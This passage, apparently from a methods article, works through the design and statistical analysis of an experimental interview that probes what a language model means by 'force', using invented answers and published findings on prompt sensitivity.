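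Others warn that similar answers can have different causes. Tufino and colleagues compared chatbots with 267 physics students but caution that the processes behind their answers are fundamentally different. Xu and colleagues point out that a child's mistakes come from incomplete knowledge, whereas a model playing a child usually has more knowledge than the child would. Another reason for caution is that models may make mistakes no person would make, as Mancoridis and colleagues argue. Confidence ratings also call for caution. In the heat-and-temperature study, they were useless because the chatbots always reported being sure.

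The two sides partly have different uses of the comparison in mind. An interviewer asking whether friction is a force needs only an interviewee who can sort examples, and can test the answers against a rule whether they come from a student or a model. The comparison is much less reliable for explaining an answer or predicting what would change it. The psychiatrist predicted that Claude would function well while carrying distress rooted in a fear of failure. This could describe a person, but Claude has no past in which such a fear could have developed.

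A teacher who sees a pupil subtract the smaller digit from the larger has good reason to expect a lesson on borrowing to help more than telling the pupil to try again. But when GPT-OSS-120B was in the pupil's role, the lesson and the instruction to try again worked almost equally well.

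## An interview design worked through

A language model can start every session fresh, so an interviewer can plan the questions more like an experiment. This example investigates what a model means by "force". The interviewed model's answers are all invented, but the findings about real models are not.

Before seeing any answers, the interviewer writes down three rival readings:

- **Newtonian:** a force on an object is a push or pull from something else.
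- **Stored force:** a moving object carries a force in the direction it is moving, and an object at rest has none.
- **Guessing:** no rule connects the answers.

The second is close to what many students meant when they said that the golfer's hit was still in the ball.

### Twelve cards

A physicist would say yes to all four cards that Osborne and Gilbert printed, because gravity acts in each case. The interviewer can avoid this by asking about one horizontal direction, such as whether there is a force towards a jetty on a canoe gliding towards it. Gravity then doesn't matter, and friction and air resistance push the canoe the other way. The interviewer's cards are short written descriptions, because models often misread pictures.

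The last column gives the invented answers from one session. The table groups the cards for readability, but the model would see them shuffled.

| Card and direction asked about | Newtonian | Stored force | Model (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A canoe glides across a still lake, paddle out of the water (towards the jetty ahead) | no | yes | yes |
| A dart is halfway to the board (towards the board) | no | yes | yes |
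| An uncoupled wagon rolls along level track in still air (forwards) | no | yes | yes |
| A suitcase is still sliding after someone shoved it (forwards) | no | yes | yes |
| A woman pushes a wardrobe that will not move (away from her) | yes | no | no |
| A magnet sits on a fridge door (towards the door) | yes | no | yes |
| Wind blows on a boat that a taut rope holds still (downwind) | yes | no | no |
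| A dog strains at a lead tied to a post (on the post, towards the dog) | yes | no | no |
| A tug tows a barge (forwards) | yes | yes | yes |
| A child pushes a moving trolley (forwards) | yes | yes | yes |
| A car is parked on a level street in still air (forwards) | no | no | no |
| A cup stands on a level table (towards the window) | no | no | no |

The first two readings disagree on the first eight cards and agree on the last four, which are controls. A model that gets the controls wrong may not have understood the task.

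Each reading predicts six yeses and six noes. This balance matters because many models lean towards one answer whatever the question. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models questions such as whether someone who is "probably" going to a party "might" be there. They scored each model by the lower of its accuracy when the right answer was yes and its accuracy when it was no, so a model that always said yes would score zero. Only nine models beat chance. The invented model's answers match the stored-force reading on all six cards where that reading predicts yes and on five of the six where it predicts no, so its score by the same method is about 83 per cent.

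### Twenty sessions

The interviewer gives the model all twelve cards in each of 20 fresh sessions, shuffling them before each one. In ten sessions the interviewer asks "Is there a force on the canoe towards the jetty?" and in the other ten, "Does the canoe have a force on it towards the jetty?" For each wording, the instructions list the possible answers as "yes or no" in five sessions and "no or yes" in the other five.

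The order of the answers is worth varying because it can matter more than the wording of the question. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) put factual and opinion questions to models from four openly available families, with the randomness switched off. They changed one feature of the prompt at a time and measured how many of the versions produced the model's most common answer.

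| What changed | Factual questions (%) | Opinion questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 48.5 | 32.8 |
| Labels, such as numbers for letters | 82.7 | 77.1 |
| Layout | 87.3 | 74.3 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 93.8 | 88.8 |

For comparison, a model that always picked the first of four options would score 25 per cent if each option appeared first equally often.

The effect is much smaller in some other studies. *AuAu* (2026), which measures authoritarian attitudes in models, found that reversing a rating scale moved the average rating by only about 0.03, though individual answers could have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out. The effect also depends on the type of model. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) had 20 models choose between gambles and found that the order of the gambles hardly affected the leading reasoning models but strongly affected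 conversational ones.

In recent models, an apparent effect of answer order may be mostly ordinary variation. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), Ok, Park and Lee gave three OpenAI models multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders, and also asked each question twice in the same order. Reordering the options changed 1.6 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers, and repeating the question changed 1.7 per cent. The corresponding figures were 6.7 and 6.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 21.0 and 16.8 per cent for GPT-6 Luna. Only Luna's results clearly showed an effect of order. Each combination of wording and answer order gets five sessions so that the interviewer can make the same comparison.

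Neither wording contains a negative. Hasan and colleagues found that accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between equivalent ways of negating a question. When Braun changed "Do you agree" to the polite negative "Don't you agree", all five models answered "no" less often in English.

The interviewer also keeps their own opinion out of the question. *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (Khatun and Brown, 2024) tested nine models by telling them that the questioner believed a statement was true, and separately that the questioner believed it was false. GPT-3 agreed both that affirmative action was necessary and that it was not. These models are obsolete, but current ones can still be swayed. The interviewer also doesn't argue with any answer, because arguing could sway the model too, and resistance to argument is a separate test.

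Nor does either wording mention physics, which might prompt the textbook meaning. A separate set of sessions can ask about force "in physics".

The instructions should also allow the answer "it depends". *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models about their preferences and offered both this option and "equal preference". The models chose one of these two options at least 48 per cent of the time, which forcing them to choose a side would have hidden. But some models chose them almost every time, which would leave an interviewer with almost nothing to score. If a card often gets "it depends", the interviewer should look for an ambiguity in its description, such as whether there is a wind.

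Finally, all the sessions use the same answer format. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. Open-ended scores were 19.6 percentage points higher on a sycophancy test and 9.2 points lower on a general knowledge test. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because a language model graded the open-ended answers but not the multiple-choice ones. Since the effect can go in either direction, an interviewer who mixed formats could not correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

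### Why reasons come last

Osborne and Gilbert asked "Why?" after each card. With a model, it is better to get all twelve classifications first, then ask for the reason behind each.

If the model has to explain first, it may write out Newton's definition and then apply it to the card. The interviewer would learn whether the model can follow a definition it has just written, but not how it would otherwise have used the word. Asking for an explanation after each card would be only slightly better, because the explanation of the first answer could influence the second.

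Ge and colleagues showed that asking models for reasons can change their choices. When the researchers asked for a one-sentence explanation, most models chose more like someone maximising their expected winnings. When they asked for a mathematical explanation, many moved part of the way back. More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed. The researchers did not test whether the order of explanation and choice matters. An interviewer could test this by asking for the reasons first in a few extra sessions.

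The drawback of waiting to ask for reasons is that the model may invent a justification for an answer that had some other cause. The reasons are still useful for catching misreadings. If the model explains that a current is carrying the canoe, it has overlooked the word "still", and its answer doesn't count as evidence of stored force. Reasoning models usually work through a question before answering, even if nobody asks them to. The interviewer can't always prevent this, but should keep the reasoning setting the same throughout.

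### Do the two wordings agree?

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) recommends checking a model's consistency on the kind of question one plans to use before relying on its answers. The interviewer can do this with a pilot. Suppose the pilot uses 40 other everyday situations and puts each to the model once in each wording, in separate sessions. These are the invented results:

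| | Second wording: yes | Second wording: no |
|---|---|---|
| First wording: yes | 25 | 3 |
| First wording: no | 3 | 9 |

The answers agree on 34 of the 40 situations, or 85 per cent. But the model answered yes 70 per cent of the time with each wording, so the two sets of answers would agree in 58 per cent of cases even if they were unrelated. Both would be yes in $0.7 \times 0.7 = 49$ per cent of cases and both would be no in $0.3 \times 0.3 = 9$ per cent.

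Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.64$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa has the same form as Mancoridis and Hitzig's adjusted score, but here the chance level depends on how often the model says yes. If the model had said yes half the time with each wording, 85 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. If it had said yes 90 per cent of the time with each, the same agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.17.

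Whether 0.64 is good enough depends on how consistently the model answers when the wording stays the same. Suppose the interviewer repeats the first wording and the answers change for four of the 40 situations. The second wording changed six answers, and that difference could easily be chance, so the interviewer can keep both wordings. If repetition had changed no answers, it would be worth looking for something in the six situations that the model interpreted differently under the second wording.

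### Stored force or guessing?

In the invented session, seven of the eight answers that matter fit stored force. To compare this reading with guessing, the interviewer needs to allow for slips, since a model that follows a rule may still misapply it. Suppose it slips 10 per cent of the time. The controls can help set this figure, because both rules give the same answers on them.

If the model follows the stored-force rule, the probability of these eight answers is

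$$0.9^7 \times 0.1 \approx 0.048$$

If the model is picking each answer by coin toss, the probability of these eight answers is $0.5^8$, or about 0.0039. The answers are about 12 times more likely under stored force than under coin tossing. They are about half a million times less likely under the Newtonian reading than under stored force, because the Newtonian reading requires seven slips.

The exact slip rate makes little difference here. A rate of 5 per cent gives a ratio of about 9, and 20 per cent gives about 11. The interviewer's prior beliefs matter more. If guessing and stored force seemed equally plausible beforehand, the odds are now 12 to 1 in favour of stored force. If guessing seemed four times as plausible, they are only 3 to 1.

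A guesser could also lean towards yes. The model said yes to five of these eight cards, so the best-fitting guesser says yes five-eighths of the time. The answers are still 9.5 times as likely under stored force as under this guesser. The balanced cards help here, because if stored force had predicted yes on all eight and the model had said yes to seven, a guesser that said yes to any card 90 per cent of the time would have explained the answers equally well.

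There may also be a rule that the interviewer hasn't considered. Someone might think that an object has a force on it if it is moving or if something is pushing it. They would say yes to all eight cards and so match each of the first two readings on four, as a guesser would on average. The controls would distinguish this person from someone who always says yes, because the first would say no to the parked car and the cup. In the invented session, this combined rule needs three slips to explain the answers and fits them 81 times worse than stored force does.

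### More sessions or more cards?

Multiplying the ratio of 12 by another 12 for every further session that gives the same result would overstate the evidence, because a model can guess in two ways. It might pick a new answer at random every time, or it might have an arbitrary answer to each card that it always repeats. Twenty identical sessions rule out the first but are almost no evidence against the second, because a model with fixed arbitrary answers needs to match the rule by luck only once. For this reason, Kamal and colleagues did not treat a model's answers to versions of the same question as independent in their statistical tests.

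New cards do add evidence. If the slips are independent, each new answer that fits stored force multiplies the ratio by $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, and each answer that doesn't fit multiplies it by $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. Eight new cards with seven fits would raise the ratio from about 12 to about 150. The cards have to describe different situations, though. Replacing the canoe with a kayak is close to asking the same question again. A better card would describe a braking train and ask whether there is a force on it towards the rear. A Newtonian would say yes, because the brakes make the rails push the train backwards, and a believer in stored force would say no.

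Repeating the interview still helps explain an answer that doesn't fit the rule. If the model answers yes to the fridge magnet in two sessions out of 20, it's probably a slip, but if it does so in 19, the rule has an exception. "Magnetic force" is a common phrase, so the model may call magnetism a force while otherwise using the word for motion. The interviewer could test this by asking about a compass needle that someone is holding still, or a paper clip stuck to a magnet.

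### When an average looks like noise

Suppose another model gives only Newtonian answers in ten sessions and only stored-force answers in the other ten. On each of the eight cards where the two readings disagree, it answers yes half the time. Someone who averaged the answers to each card over the 20 sessions would conclude that the model was guessing, even though its answers were coherent within every session.

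The interviewer can avoid this mistake by scoring each session before combining them. The table shows how many of the eight answers fit stored force.

| Answers that fit stored force | This model: sessions | Coin-tossing: expected sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 3 to 5 | 0 | 14.2 |
| 6 or 7 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.1 |

The controls give another clue. This model gets them right every time, but a coin-tosser would get only half of them right.

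The interviewer next looks for what makes the model switch. If all ten Newtonian sessions used the second wording, answers to the two wordings would agree only on the four controls. With yes answers at 50 per cent, kappa would be −0.33. A negative kappa means the answers disagree more than chance would explain, which is a sign that the model is following two rules rather than no rule. If neither the wording nor the order of the answers explains the switch, the model may be settling on a reading with its first answer and keeping to it in later answers. The interviewer could test this by starting several sessions with the same card and checking whether the first answer predicts the rest.

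Combining results from different models can hide just as much. Gringras found that one way of splitting a task among several copies of a model lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy questions by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Averaging the two changes would show almost no effect. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found that the preferences of nine openly available models depended more on the model than on the wording of the prompt.

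Even a statistic designed to measure bias can have this problem. Ok and colleagues studied a common one, which measures how unevenly a model's answers fall on the letters A, B, C and D. They proved that, when every option appears equally often in every position, this statistic equals the share of questions on which the model changes its choice when the options move, multiplied by how unevenly its answers to those questions fall on the letters. A model that changes its choice on 40 per cent of questions with an unevenness of 0.05 gets the same score, 0.02, as one that changes on 10 per cent with an unevenness of 0.20, although the first would be much harder to interview.

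Combining answers can also make them look more settled than they are. When Ok and colleagues combined the answers from each order of the options with those from the reverse order, many answers stopped changing, but about two in five of these were wrong.

### A second task

So far, the interview has used only one kind of task, which an early study suggests is risky. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, used three tasks to map how people and models relate 30 tools and reptiles. The tasks were to list the features of each thing, choose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and rate the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. The three human maps agreed closely, each accounting for 72 to 96 per cent of the variation in another. GPT-3's maps from the first two tasks also agreed fairly well, at 72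 per cent, but its similarity ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in either.

The comparison favours people somewhat. The human maps pooled answers from many participants, including about a thousand Belgian students for the features, so they show that a group's concepts agree across tasks. Any one participant might have been less coherent. Tools are also easy to tell from reptiles, so any two reasonable maps are more likely to agree.

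GPT-3 is long obsolete, and nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison with current models. Later work on models' internal representations is more favourable. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that better-performing models were more similar to one another in how their concepts relate.

A disagreement between tasks may also mean that one of them is a poor measure. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) gave eight small models two tasks involving 5,000 nouns. In one, the model picked the two words most related to a given noun from a list of 16. In the other, it named any five words that came to mind. Word similarities calculated from the first task correlated at 0.43 with similarities in the model's internal activity, compared with 0.18 for the second. The researchers think free association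 did worse because the answers were so varied that few nouns shared any. This is a reason to prefer fixed choices when mapping a concept, though open questions may still suggest rules the interviewer hasn't thought of.

A suitable second task for "force" is to ask whether, as far as forces go, the gliding canoe is more like the moving trolley or the parked car. A Newtonian would choose the car, because nothing is pushing either of them forwards, while someone who believes in stored force would choose the trolley. For the wardrobe that will not move, the answers are reversed.

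A model could give the same answers as a believer in stored force by ignoring the word "forces" and matching moving objects with each other. The interviewer should therefore repeat the comparisons in other sessions, asking what the objects are used for instead of asking about forces. If the model still matches by movement, its comparisons are not evidence of how it understands force. If it matches by movement only when asked about forces, its comparisons support the stored-force reading. If its comparisons are Newtonian but its classifications fit stored force, the interviewer needs new cards for both tasks to find out whether the model has two rules.
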